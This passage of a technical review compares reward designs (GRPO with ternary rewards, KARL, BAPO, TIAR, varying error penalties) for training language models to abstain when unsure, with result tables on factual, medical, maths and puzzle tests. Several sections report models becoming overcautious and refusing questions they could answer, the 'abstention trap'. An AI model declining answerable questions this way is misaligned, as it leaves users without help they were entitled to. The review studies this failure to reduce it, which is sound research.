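This is good evidence that the mathematics describes what GRPO does with real success rates, but it is a narrow test. The head makes a single yes-or-no decision, whereas a language model usually reaches "I don't know" through many word fragments it also uses for other purposes. Che and colleagues also trained full models, but with an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so those runs can't show whether a model trained with GRPO at λ = 4.5 would end up with a threshold near 0.5. Their analysis also leaves out some ordinary features of GRPO, such as the limit on how far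 a fragment's probability can change.

The result does not affect *TruthRL*, which already uses λ = 1, so replacing its penalty with 1 changes nothing. It matters to a developer who raises λ, for example for medical questions, and assumes that GRPO will train the model to apply the stricter threshold.

### Subtracting only the mean

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. Che and colleagues discuss two algorithms that do this. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", instead subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group. For groups of eight, the result is 8/7 times the Dr. GRPO value.

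Without the division, a lone correct answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of 0.875, and a lone wrong answer has an advantage of −3.94 when λ = 4.5. At p = 0.7 these average to about −0.57, so the model learns to decline, as intended. At every answer rate, the average push towards answering is proportional to (1+λ)p − λ, so it changes sign at p = λ/(1+λ).

Without the division, a large penalty has its full effect on the size of the updates. For a question with p = 0.3, raising λ from 1 to 50 makes the average push against answering about 87 times as strong. With the division, in groups of 256 and at an answer rate of 5%, the push only roughly doubles. Some developers may want that damping, because one unlucky error at λ = 50 could otherwise dominate a batch of updates. But the division also makes the threshold move when answers become rare.

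DAPO, another variant of GRPO, keeps the division but discards groups in which all rewards are equal and samples replacements. This avoids updates from which the model learns nothing, but if the model answers only one time in a thousand, DAPO has to sample about 125 groups of eight to find one it can use. Most of the groups it keeps still have seven abstentions and one answer, so the effective penalty remains 1.

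Subtracting only the mean preserves the intended threshold in the average update, but it doesn't ensure that a model reaches it. Che and colleagues used RLOO for their full-model runs with the ternary reward, and those models still stopped answering questions they could reliably solve.

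## Precomputed labels compared with live outcomes and live estimates

R-Tuning teaches a model to abstain using labels fixed before training, while the ternary reward uses the outcome of each response. Like R-Tuning, several methods from 2026 assess whether the model knows the answer, but they estimate this during training from the current group of samples and set the reward for abstaining accordingly. For the Willenborg question, a live estimate would depend at each step on whether any of the eight current samples contained the answer Miami.

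### The ternary reward against labelled baselines

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require the model to combine several facts, and MuSiQue is by far the hardest of the four. They tested the models both with retrieved documents and from memory alone. Their main measure, which they call truthfulness, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It equals 100 times the mean ternary reward at λ = 1, so a model that refuses every question scores 0.

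The baselines include R-Tuning with the 256-sample rule and RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback). As Gao and colleagues describe it, RLKF samples the model before training and uses the consistency of the samples to rank answers, abstentions and errors. It then trains on those rankings with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The table gives truthfulness averaged over the four question sets, with the percentages of correct and wrong answers in brackets.

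| Method | Llama, from memory | Llama, with retrieval | Qwen, from memory | Qwen, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | −20.9 (32.1, 53.1) | −16.4 (37.7, 54.1) | −38.7 (22.7, 61.4) | −7.9 (38.6, 46.5) |
| R-Tuning | −13.6 (19.9, 33.5) | −8.7 (40.1, 48.8) | −1.5 (9.8, 11.3) | 2.1 (37.7, 35.6) |
| RLKF | −9.8 (24.9, 34.7) | 1.6 (37.0, 35.4) | −22.6 (16.5, 39.1) | 12.6 (31.3, 18.7) |
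| Binary reward | −26.7 (36.7, 63.3) | 4.5 (52.2, 47.7) | −42.0 (28.6, 70.6) | −2.3 (47.9, 50.1) |
| Ternary reward | 10.5 (31.0, 20.5) | 25.6 (44.4, 18.8) | 5.7 (18.6, 12.9) | 23.1 (37.6, 14.6) |

The ternary reward has the best average in every column and leads in 14 of the 16 individual comparisons. R-Tuning is about a point ahead in the other two, Qwen's results from memory on Natural Questions and MuSiQue.

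The ternary reward trains for truthfulness, so some of this lead comes from the choice of measure. The bracketed figures show how far the lead holds under other penalties. With retrieval, the ternary Llama gives 7.8 fewer correct answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the binary Llama. It is therefore the better model unless λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a correct one, is below about 0.27. The case for the ternary reward over R-Tuning is weaker when Qwen answers from memory. R-Tuning then gives 1.6 fewer wrong answers and 8.8 fewer correct ones, so it is the better choice if λ exceeds 5.5.

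On MuSiQue, the ternary models scored between −0.6 and −7.7 in all four settings, so refusing every question would have scored slightly higher. Answering from memory, Llama got 8.2% of the questions right and 16.0% wrong. About a third of its attempts succeeded, although at λ = 1 answering is worthwhile only when the probability of success is above one half. Prompting alone scored −54.2 in the same setting, so Llama kept much of the caution it learned on CRAG, but the threshold apparently didn't carry over in full to these harder questions.

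Wei and colleagues tested the ternary reward on two subsets of CRAG questions. The first contained questions that almost no method answered correctly. Llama trained with the ternary reward abstained on 84.5% of these and got the rest wrong, while Llama trained with the binary reward gave a wrong answer nearly every time. The second contained questions that name the candidate answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?" Wrong answers fell from 39.8% with prompting to 16.5% with the ternary reward, mostly because correct answers rose from about 50% to 69%. Abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. A blind guess between two candidates is right half the time, which is the threshold for answering at λ = 1, so the reward does not favor abstaining on such questions.

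R-Tuning's results have at least two causes that can't be separated using the table. One is the lenient 256-sample rule, under which R-Tuning's Llama still answered 89% of the questions with retrieval. The other is the training method. When Llama answered from memory, conventional fine-tuning on the reference answers, without knowledge labels, lowered its accuracy from 32.1% to 24.8%. Some of R-Tuning's lost accuracy may therefore come from copying reference answers rather than from the labels.

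### Adding labels to the reward

A fairer test of labels keeps the reinforcement learning and changes only the reward, as Wei and colleagues did with Llama and retrieval. On questions that the 256-sample rule marked unknown, abstaining earned 1 and any other response earned −1. They used the ordinary reward on the remaining questions.

| Reward | Truthfulness | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
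| Binary | 4.5 | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| Binary with labels | 11.7 | 50.0% | 11.7% | 38.3% |
| Ternary | 25.6 | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| Ternary with labels | 23.2 | 42.1% | 39.0% | 18.9% |

Labels help the binary reward because they give abstaining a higher expected reward than guessing on questions the model never got right. Guessing still has the higher expected reward on a question like Willenborg's, which counts as known at p = 0.3, so the model keeps guessing. This probably explains why the binary reward with labels still produced twice as many wrong answers as the plain ternary reward.

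With the ternary reward, labels lowered truthfulness by 2.4 points. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels becoming outdated during training. The arithmetic of GRPO supports part of that explanation. If a question marked unknown produces only wrong answers and abstentions, the label raises the reward for abstaining from 0 to 1, but the group still contains only two different rewards, so the advantages do not change. The label can change the update only if at least one sample is correct.

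When that happens, training with the label makes the correct answer less likely. In the earlier group of one Miami, five other cities and two abstentions, Miami has an advantage of 2.12 under the plain ternary reward. If the question is labeled "unknown", Miami earns −1 like the wrong cities, and its advantage falls to −0.58. The measured loss fits this account, since the share of correct answers fell by 2.3 points while the share of wrong answers hardly changed.

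But a correct sample on a question marked unknown doesn't have to mean the model has learned something since, because the label may have been misleading from the start. Wei and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 for the labels and 1.0 during training. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, so the answers in training were more varied and may have included correct ones that the labelling missed. When p is very small, the model can also fail 256 times and then answer correctly by luck.

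No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of stale labels. A direct test would repeat the 256 samples at intervals during training, update the labels and change nothing else. The closest evidence is a comparison with DPO. Llama scored −10.1 after training once on preference pairs from fixed labels. Wei and colleagues then repeatedly rebuilt the pairs from the latest model and trained again, and Llama scored −4.4, −0.1, 12.6 and −2.0 in successive rounds. Fresh data may explain the rise, but each round also added training, and the last round undid most of the gain.

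The 2.4-point drop could also be chance. The score fell on all four question sets, by 1.4 to 4.5 points, but all four drops come from the same pair of trained models, so they aren't four independent confirmations. The ablation does support the claim that labels made this way add nothing useful to a ternary reward, which one would expect from the arithmetic even if the labels never went stale.

### Transfer to mathematics

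Wei and colleagues also tested their CRAG-trained Llama models on GSM8K, whose problems have little to do with remembered facts.

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 83.0% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Conventional fine-tuning | 16.3% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 91.3% | 6.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning | 79.5% | 0.9% | 19.6% |
| Ternary reward | 84.6% | 2.7% | 12.7% |

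R-Tuning's collapse on GSM8K, where it refused most problems, seems to come from the text that the model copied in training, with the labels playing at most a small part. Conventional fine-tuning, in the second row, used no abstention labels and still reduced accuracy to 16.3%, probably because copying short reference answers taught the model to skip the working. If R-Tuning did similar damage, declining most problems was reasonable. The method in the fourth row also sorts questions into known and unknown, but it trains on reasoning that the model wrote itself. It kept most of the accuracy and hardly ever refused.

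The ternary reward did not hurt performance on GSM8K and slightly reduced errors, though a model that abstains on only 2.7% of problems gives little evidence about how well it chooses them. Gao and colleagues trained their own ternary Llama on Natural Questions and found almost the same GSM8K result, with 85.5% correct and 3.0% abstentions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the same model had 53.4% accuracy and a 28.1% abstention rate, compared with 64.3% and 2.1% with prompting. The GSM8K results therefore don't establish that training on factual questions preserves performance on reasoning tasks in general.

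### KARL's estimate from the current group

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, classifies each question as known or unknown at each training step, using the eight responses that GRPO already samples. If at least one response is correct, the question counts as known. Correct answers then earn 1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. The estimate is always current because it describes the same model that the update is about to change.

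The rule acts roughly like the binary reward when a group contains a correct answer and like the ternary reward when it doesn't. The table shows the advantage of each abstention in four groups of eight, with λ = 1 for the ternary reward.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstaining | Binary | Ternary | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | −0.38 | +0.71 | −0.38 |
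| 4 | 2 | 2 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.00 |

KARL and the ternary reward produce different updates only when a group contains correct answers, errors and abstentions. In every other group the rewards take at most two values, so the updates are identical. In the Willenborg group (third row), the ternary reward pushes the model towards abstaining because five of six attempts failed, while KARL pushes it away from abstaining because one succeeded.

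### How group size sets the threshold

KARL has no penalty λ to adjust, but its rule still implies a threshold. Suppose one of the G samples abstains and the other G − 1 all attempt the question. The abstention earns 1 if every attempt fails, which has probability (1 − p)^(G−1), and −1 otherwise. Had the same sample attempted an answer, it would have earned 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. On average, therefore, abstaining earns more when

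(1 − p)^(G−1) > p.

The next table lists the thresholds at which the two sides are equal. Its last two columns give the penalty that would set the same threshold under a ternary reward and the answer rate that Gao and colleagues measured for Llama on Natural Questions.

| Group size G | Implied threshold | Equivalent λ | Measured answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 43% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 59% |
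| 16 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 58% |

This calculation uses raw rewards, before GRPO turns them into advantages. Including GRPO's division raises the figure for groups of eight only slightly, to about 0.22. So at p = 0.3, a model trained with KARL should answer the Willenborg question if the group size is 8 or 16 and decline it if the group size is 4. This is because a larger group is more likely to include a lucky success, and one success is enough to lower the reward for abstaining.

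The measurements only partly match the calculation. Doubling the group from 4 to 8 raised the answer rate by 16 points, as expected from a lower threshold, but doubling it again to 16 made almost no difference. Gao and colleagues attribute the result for groups of 4 to noise, since a few samples often miss an answer that the model could give. This explanation describes the same effect, but it treats the larger group as more accurate without accounting for its more permissive standard. They recommend 8 because 16 requires more computation and brought no gain.

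The calculation also assumes that all the other samples attempt an answer. If only m of them do, abstaining earns more than answering when (1 − p)^m > p. At p = 0.3, this holds only when m is three or less. So given the same knowledge of a question, KARL's reward pushes a model that usually abstains to abstain more and a model that usually answers to answer more. The result of training therefore depends partly on the model's starting habit. A ternary reward avoids this, at least in raw reward, because the reward for abstaining doesn't depend on the other samples.

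### The abstention trap and the two stages

Gao and colleagues designed KARL after seeing problems in training with a ternary reward. They trained Llama on Natural Questions with this reward in batches of 64, 128 and 256, and the share of correct answers dropped early in all three runs. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. They call this the "abstention trap" and attribute it to the many early groups that contain only errors and abstentions. Che and colleagues list the trap among the practical obstacles that their mathematical theory of collapse predicts.

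If that diagnosis is right, KARL's reward can't avoid the trap by itself, because it gives those groups exactly the same advantages as the ternary reward. The remedy lies in the training schedule:

1. In the first half of training, a binary reward applies to half of the questions and KARL's reward to the other half. Groups that mix only errors and abstentions then produce no update under the binary reward, which weakens the early push towards silence. The other half keeps some abstentions alive.
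2. In the second half of training, KARL's reward applies to every question, so the model learns to abstain where it still never succeeds.

The ablations on Natural Questions show that the schedule matters more than the reward. The first row below comes from Gao and colleagues' own ternary run, and the other rows come from variants of KARL. All the runs used Llama.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
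|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL's reward throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| Both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Without the first stage, KARL's reward gave results close to those of the ternary reward, as the comparison of advantages would suggest. Most of the extra correct answers appeared once the first stage was included. Gao and colleagues didn't test the ternary reward with the same first stage, so it might do as well as KARL with that preparation. That experiment is needed to determine whether the live estimate itself is useful.

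The second stage has a drawback too, because it reduces accuracy. The two-stage model gave 7.9 fewer correct answers and 14.7 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than a model that stayed in the first stage throughout. Gao and colleagues describe the second stage as turning errors into abstentions while largely preserving accuracy. The trade is a good one at λ = 1. Moving the switch later had the expected effect, with 43.9% correct and 24.0% wrong when the first stage lasted three quarters of training.

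Changing the share of questions under the binary reward gave a less regular pattern. At shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, the final model answered 65%, 59% and 53% of the questions, although more binary reward should encourage answering. At 100%, the model had stopped abstaining by the end of the first stage and never abstained again. Differences of a few points between these runs may therefore be noise.

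The live estimate also depends on the training questions being hard enough. Gao and colleagues built one training set on which the original Llama was right about 10% of the time, and another on which it was right about 90%. The hard set gave nearly the same result as the ordinary one. After training on the easy set, the model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Almost every group in that training had contained a correct answer, so abstaining had almost never received the higher reward.

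### Where KARL beats the ternary reward

On Natural Questions, KARL's Llama answers more questions than the ternary one, giving 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per hundred questions. It therefore scores higher if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a correct one, is below 1.5. The next table repeats this calculation for all the factual and multiple-choice tests that Gao and colleagues ran. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions with answer options. Each of the middle columns lists the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

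| Model and test | KARL | Ternary reward | KARL better if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | 0.75 |
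| Qwen, TriviaQA | 51.7 / 30.9 / 17.4 | 39.2 / 52.2 / 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 43.0 / 35.2 / 21.8 | 25.2 / 67.8 / 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 87.2 / 2.3 / 10.5 | 83.6 / 8.2 / 8.2 | 1.6 |

At λ = 1, KARL scores higher than the ternary models in seven of the eight comparisons, clearly so in some. That is a real success, because the ternary models were trained for that exact penalty and should have been hard to beat. KARL probably did better because the ternary runs became too cautious early and never learned as many answers. At λ = 3, the ternary models score higher in six of the eight. None of these results favours KARL for medical questions, where λ might be far higher.

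Gao and colleagues report a wider lead because they rank the methods by a reliability score, (1 − U)(1 − F) + UT, where T, U and F are the shares of correct answers, abstentions and errors. KARL has the highest score in every comparison, including Qwen on Natural Questions, where it scores 51.3 against 26.0 for the ternary reward. But if a model answers fewer than half of the questions, turning an abstention into a wrong answer can raise its score. Replacing ten abstentions per hundred questions with wrong answers would raise the ternary Qwen's score from 26.0 to 31.6. The score therefore exaggerates the weakness of a cautious model, and the break-even penalties are a better guide.

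These ternary figures aren't comparable with those of Wei and colleagues. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, with no written reasoning and responses of at most 64 tokens. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and allowed room for reasoning.

### The same rule in search agents

A few months before KARL, *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the same test for models that look up information in several steps before answering. A correct answer earns up to 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0.5 only if none of the eight sampled answers is correct. Trained with this reward alone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began saying "I don't know" instead of searching harder, and its accuracy improved less than with a reward for correctness.

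Their remedy resembles KARL's first stage but depends on what happens in training. The reward for abstaining stays off at the start, except when abstentions fall below 5% of responses. It turns on fully once accuracy on validation questions has stopped improving for five steps. Even then, it stays off for any question where the samples contain many different answers, because Liu and colleagues think this variety shows that the model is still exploring. This last condition is debatable, since scattered wrong answers are often a sign of guessing, which is when a user would most want the model to abstain.

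Liu and colleagues also compared the live test directly with a fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining. Averaged over four sets of multi-step questions, the small Qwen model gave these results:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPO | 44.8% | 16.8% | 38.4% |
| BAPO without its controls on timing and variety | 37.8% | 35.2% | 27.0% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 30.6% | 53.1% | 16.3% |

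They interpret the last row as extreme over-caution. However, rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error are equivalent to λ = 1, ignoring the partial credit that BAPO gives for answers that overlap with the reference. At that penalty, the fixed reward scores 14.3 points per hundred questions and BAPO scores 6.4. BAPO scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.64 of the reward for a correct answer. The live test lowers the threshold, so differences in abstention rates reflect both the quality of the estimate and a change in when the model should abstain.

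Liu and colleagues also checked which questions BAPO declined. A model trained only for correctness failed all five attempts on about three quarters of them and succeeded at least once on the rest. Declining some of the rest may still have been sensible, because one success in five attempts is below the threshold for answering at λ = 1.

### Using the share of correct samples

KARL and BAPO check only whether any sample is correct, so one success in seven attempts counts the same as seven. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses p̂, the fraction of attempts in the current group that were correct. It first calculates the ordinary GRPO advantages for a ternary reward with λ = 1, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention.

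In the Willenborg group, p̂ is 1/6, so each abstention's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37. In a group with four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, it falls from −0.30 to −0.63. Both the original advantage and the addition change sign at p̂ = 0.5, so TIAR keeps the ternary reward's threshold but encourages abstention more strongly below it and discourages it more strongly above it. Groups with only errors and abstentions get the largest addition, 1 point, so the method does nothing to counter the imbalance that Gao and colleagues blame for the abstention trap.

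Pan and colleagues add the term after normalisation so that it leaves the advantages of correct and wrong answers unchanged. They first tried using 1 − 2p̂ directly as the reward for abstaining, but on a hard question this raises the group's average reward and makes a rare correct answer stand out less. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points, and the quality of abstention barely changed.

The evidence that TIAR improves on the plain ternary reward is weak. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B once each on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. They measured the F1 score for abstention, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. With Llama, TIAR scored higher than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good and the datasets independent, TIAR would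 have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring higher on at least 17.

The TIAR abstract claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but the main table doesn't support this for either model. The averages are also inconsistent, since one comparison gives the plain ternary reward 72.45, while another ranks TIAR above it with 71.9. AbstentionBench includes many unanswerable questions, so it tests only indirectly whether TIAR helps a model judge its own memory.

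*REIN* (2026), a later paper, keeps the simpler test. It counts a question as within the model's reach if at least one sampled response ends in a verified correct answer, and it penalises unnecessary abstention. The paper acknowledges that this boundary depends on the current model, the group size and the sampling settings, so the test doesn't show whether the knowledge is missing from the model's parameters.

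*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents and adjusts the reward for refusing using training history instead of the current group. The adjustment depends on how far the overall refusal rate exceeds a target. Because that rate varies with the choice of questions, the method uses a running average and changes the reward only in steps. This may keep an agent from drifting into constant refusal, but the adjustment applies to easy and hard questions alike. The confidence required to answer one question would therefore depend on how often the agent had recently refused others. With rewards of 1 and −1 for correct and wrong answers, for example, lowering the reward for refusing from 0 to −0.5 would lower the required confidence from 0.50 to 0.25.

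## How the penalty for errors changes answer rates

In theory, a model trained with a higher penalty λ abstains on the questions it is least likely to get right. At λ = 5 it should answer when its chance of success exceeds 83%, and at λ = 10 when it exceeds 91%. The questions that only the λ = 5 model answers should therefore have success probabilities between 83% and 91%. Conditional accuracy, which papers usually report, is a weaker test because it only has to exceed the threshold. A model that answered only its easiest questions would pass at any penalty. Readers can also apply the stricter test to the published results by comparing how many correct and wrong answers disappear each time the penalty rises.

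### Mathematics problems at five penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each copy had a different penalty for errors, but all five started from the same short warm-up that taught the required answer format. The table shows results on 2,538 validation problems, with 16 attempts at each.

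| Penalty λ | Answering threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The first increase in λ lost by far the fewest correct answers for each wrong answer removed. Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed 5.2 wrong answers and 0.9 correct ones per hundred problems. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed 2.5 wrong answers and 19 correct ones. That is a poor trade for most purposes, but it improves the score at λ = 10, where 2.5 wrong answers lose 25 points.

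### Medical questions

For medical questions, which depend more on recall than on reasoning, Mohamadi and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, the entrance-exam collection that Jha and colleagues also used. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option, then tested the models on held-out MedMCQA questions and on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient and are about ten times as long.

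| Penalty λ | MedMCQA answer rate | MedMCQA conditional accuracy | MedQA answer rate | MedQA conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 0.4% | – | 0.5% | – |

The same penalties that reduced the mathematics model's answers by a third made this model refuse almost every question. At λ = 10, it should answer only when it is at least 91% confident, and the λ = 5 model was right on only 87% of the few questions it answered. The chance of a correct answer probably did exceed 91% for some of those questions, so refusing almost everything is slightly too cautious. At the λ of 100 that Mohamadi and colleagues suggest for medical diagnosis, a model of this quality would answer practically nothing.

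### The answers that the models gave up

The next table shows the share of lost answers that had been correct for each increase in the penalty. On MATH, for example, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed 18.96 correct and 2.48 wrong answers per hundred problems, so 88% of the lost answers were correct. If the models followed the thresholds exactly, each share would fall within the range in the second column.

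| Change in λ | Predicted range | MATH | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0–50% | 14% | 39% | 40% |
| 1 to 2 | 50–67% | 90% | 49% | 48% |
| 2 to 5 | 67–83% | 83% | 69% | 69% |
| 5 to 10 | 83–91% | 88% | about 87% | about 86% |

Nine of the twelve figures are within the range, and two others miss it by one or two points. The remaining figure is for the step from λ = 1 to λ = 2 on MATH, which removed only two answers per hundred. Since the models were trained separately, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The first row is a weak test because its range is so wide. The last row is a good test because if the λ = 10 mathematics model had declined problems at random, 94% of the answers it gave up would have been correct, the same share as for all the λ = 5 model's answers. This is the best evidence so far that the size of the penalty sets the threshold roughly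 where the theory predicts.

Mohamadi and colleagues also checked whether the models were declining the right questions by looking at how the λ = 0 model, which almost always answers, had done on the problems each model usually declined. On the 154 MATH problems that the λ = 1 model declined, the λ = 0 model was right 34% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall. On the 878 that the λ = 10 model declined, it was right 75% of the time. Both figures are below the thresholds for those penalties, 50% and 91%, and the same holds for the other penalties and for both medical tests. On average, then, the models were right to decline these questions, though they may have declined some that they should have answered.

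### Logic puzzles and a temporary refusal

Mohamadi and colleagues tested the widest range of penalties, from 0 to 20, on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out from their statements who is which. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven inhabitants, two thirds easy and one third hard. They used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a high penalty keeps its full weight in the updates.

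With no penalty, the model solved about 84% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. At λ = 1 it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and was right on about 95% of the puzzles it answered. At λ = 10 it abstained on about a third, and its conditional accuracy exceeded 99%. (One figure caption in the paper gives error rates of 10–15% for the highest penalties, which contradicts the main text.)

A solver can check a finished solution against the inhabitants' statements, so by the end of an attempt it has usually either found a consistent solution or failed to find one. Few attempts end with even odds of being correct, so a conditional accuracy of 95% is not necessarily too cautious for a threshold of 50%, and moving the threshold from 50% to 67% changes little. The mathematics and medical results vary more gradually with λ, probably because those answers are harder to check.

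The λ = 10 run also went through a temporary phase in which the model refused most easy puzzles. Around training step 80, it abstained on 97% of them. By step 300 that figure had fallen to 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Response length probably explains this. Before training, about a quarter of responses to easy puzzles and 90% of those to hard ones hit the 4,096-token limit. The chance of success was therefore well below the required 91% even on easy puzzles, so abstaining earned a higher reward on average. As the model learned to solve easy puzzles in fewer tokens, answering them began to earn more than abstaining.

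The model could discover this only because it still attempted some answers. If it attempts an answer in 3% of its responses, about 22% of groups of eight contain at least one attempt, which is enough to learn from. Knowledge labels fixed at the start with a 91% threshold would have permanently marked many of these easy puzzles as unknown. At λ = 20, however, the model came to abstain on everything and did not recover.

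The λ = 10 model was still too cautious on some puzzles. Mohamadi and colleagues picked out five that the λ = 0 model solved in 86–100% of its attempts and on which the λ = 10 model abstained 69–100% of the time. In one, the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning as the λ = 0 model but stopped just before the solution. The researchers also read 44 abstentions, of which 59% cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long", and 23% cited difficulty. The prompt included an instruction to abstain if the model couldn't reach an answer within 4,000 tokens, so some abstentions may be due more to that instruction than to doubt about the answer.

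### Testing each model under other penalties

The model trained with a given error penalty, λ, does not always score best under that penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model under every penalty. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 0 model averaged 0.84 points with no penalty for errors and −2.36 with a penalty of 20. Under the penalty of 20, the λ = 10 model averaged 0.56. The λ = 20 model scored zero because it never answered, so its training had missed a better policy.

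On MATH, the matching model scored highest under three of the five penalties. Under the other two, the next more lenient model beat it by 0.004 and 0.010 points. Such small margins are expected because a model scores about the same on questions near the threshold whether it answers or abstains. It makes sense to train models at several penalties and pick the one with the best validation score under a penalty that reflects the real harm of an error.

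The models can also work in sequence, which Mohamadi and colleagues call a cascade. The strictest model sees a question first and passes it to the next strictest if it abstains. On MATH, this gave 90.0% correct answers with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, while a majority vote over 16 answers from the λ = 0 model reached 91.1%. But the last model in the sequence hardly ever abstains, so 10.0% of the cascade's answers were wrong. At λ = 1, the full cascade scores 80.0 points per hundred problems, slightly less than the 81.4 of the λ = 1 model alone. Ending the sequence before the λ = 0 model raises the score to 81.7. The cascade is therefore mainly useful for getting many correct answers with few queries when the penalty for errors is small.

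### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues left the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the CRAG questions with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

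The abstention rate rises with the reward for abstaining, as it should. When the reward increases from 0 to 0.5, 63% of the answers replaced by abstentions had been correct, which is within the predicted range of 50–75%. When it increases from −0.5 to 0, only 13% had been correct, so the model with the −0.5 reward was answering questions that it should have declined even under its own reward.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, as measured by truthfulness, which assumes λ = 1. With a penalty of 3 points per error, which is equivalent to an abstention reward of 0.5, the third model scores 3.1 points per hundred questions and the second −1.6. The second model beats the first, by 50.1 to 48.7, even at the low penalty for which the first was trained. The experiment therefore gives a good reason not to penalise abstention on these questions, but the choice between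 rewards of 0 and 0.5 depends on how heavily errors should be penalised.

If the reward for abstaining were 1, abstaining would earn as much as a correct answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary reward like this. A response passes if it contains no factual error, so an abstention passes too. This reward gives the model no incentive to answer, so the KL penalty has to preserve answering. The answer rate depends on the weight of that penalty and on how often the model answered before this training, and there is no confidence threshold below 100% to compare it with.

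The same abstention rewards had very different effects on the two models that Jha and colleagues trained on MedMCQA. The last two columns list the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
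| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
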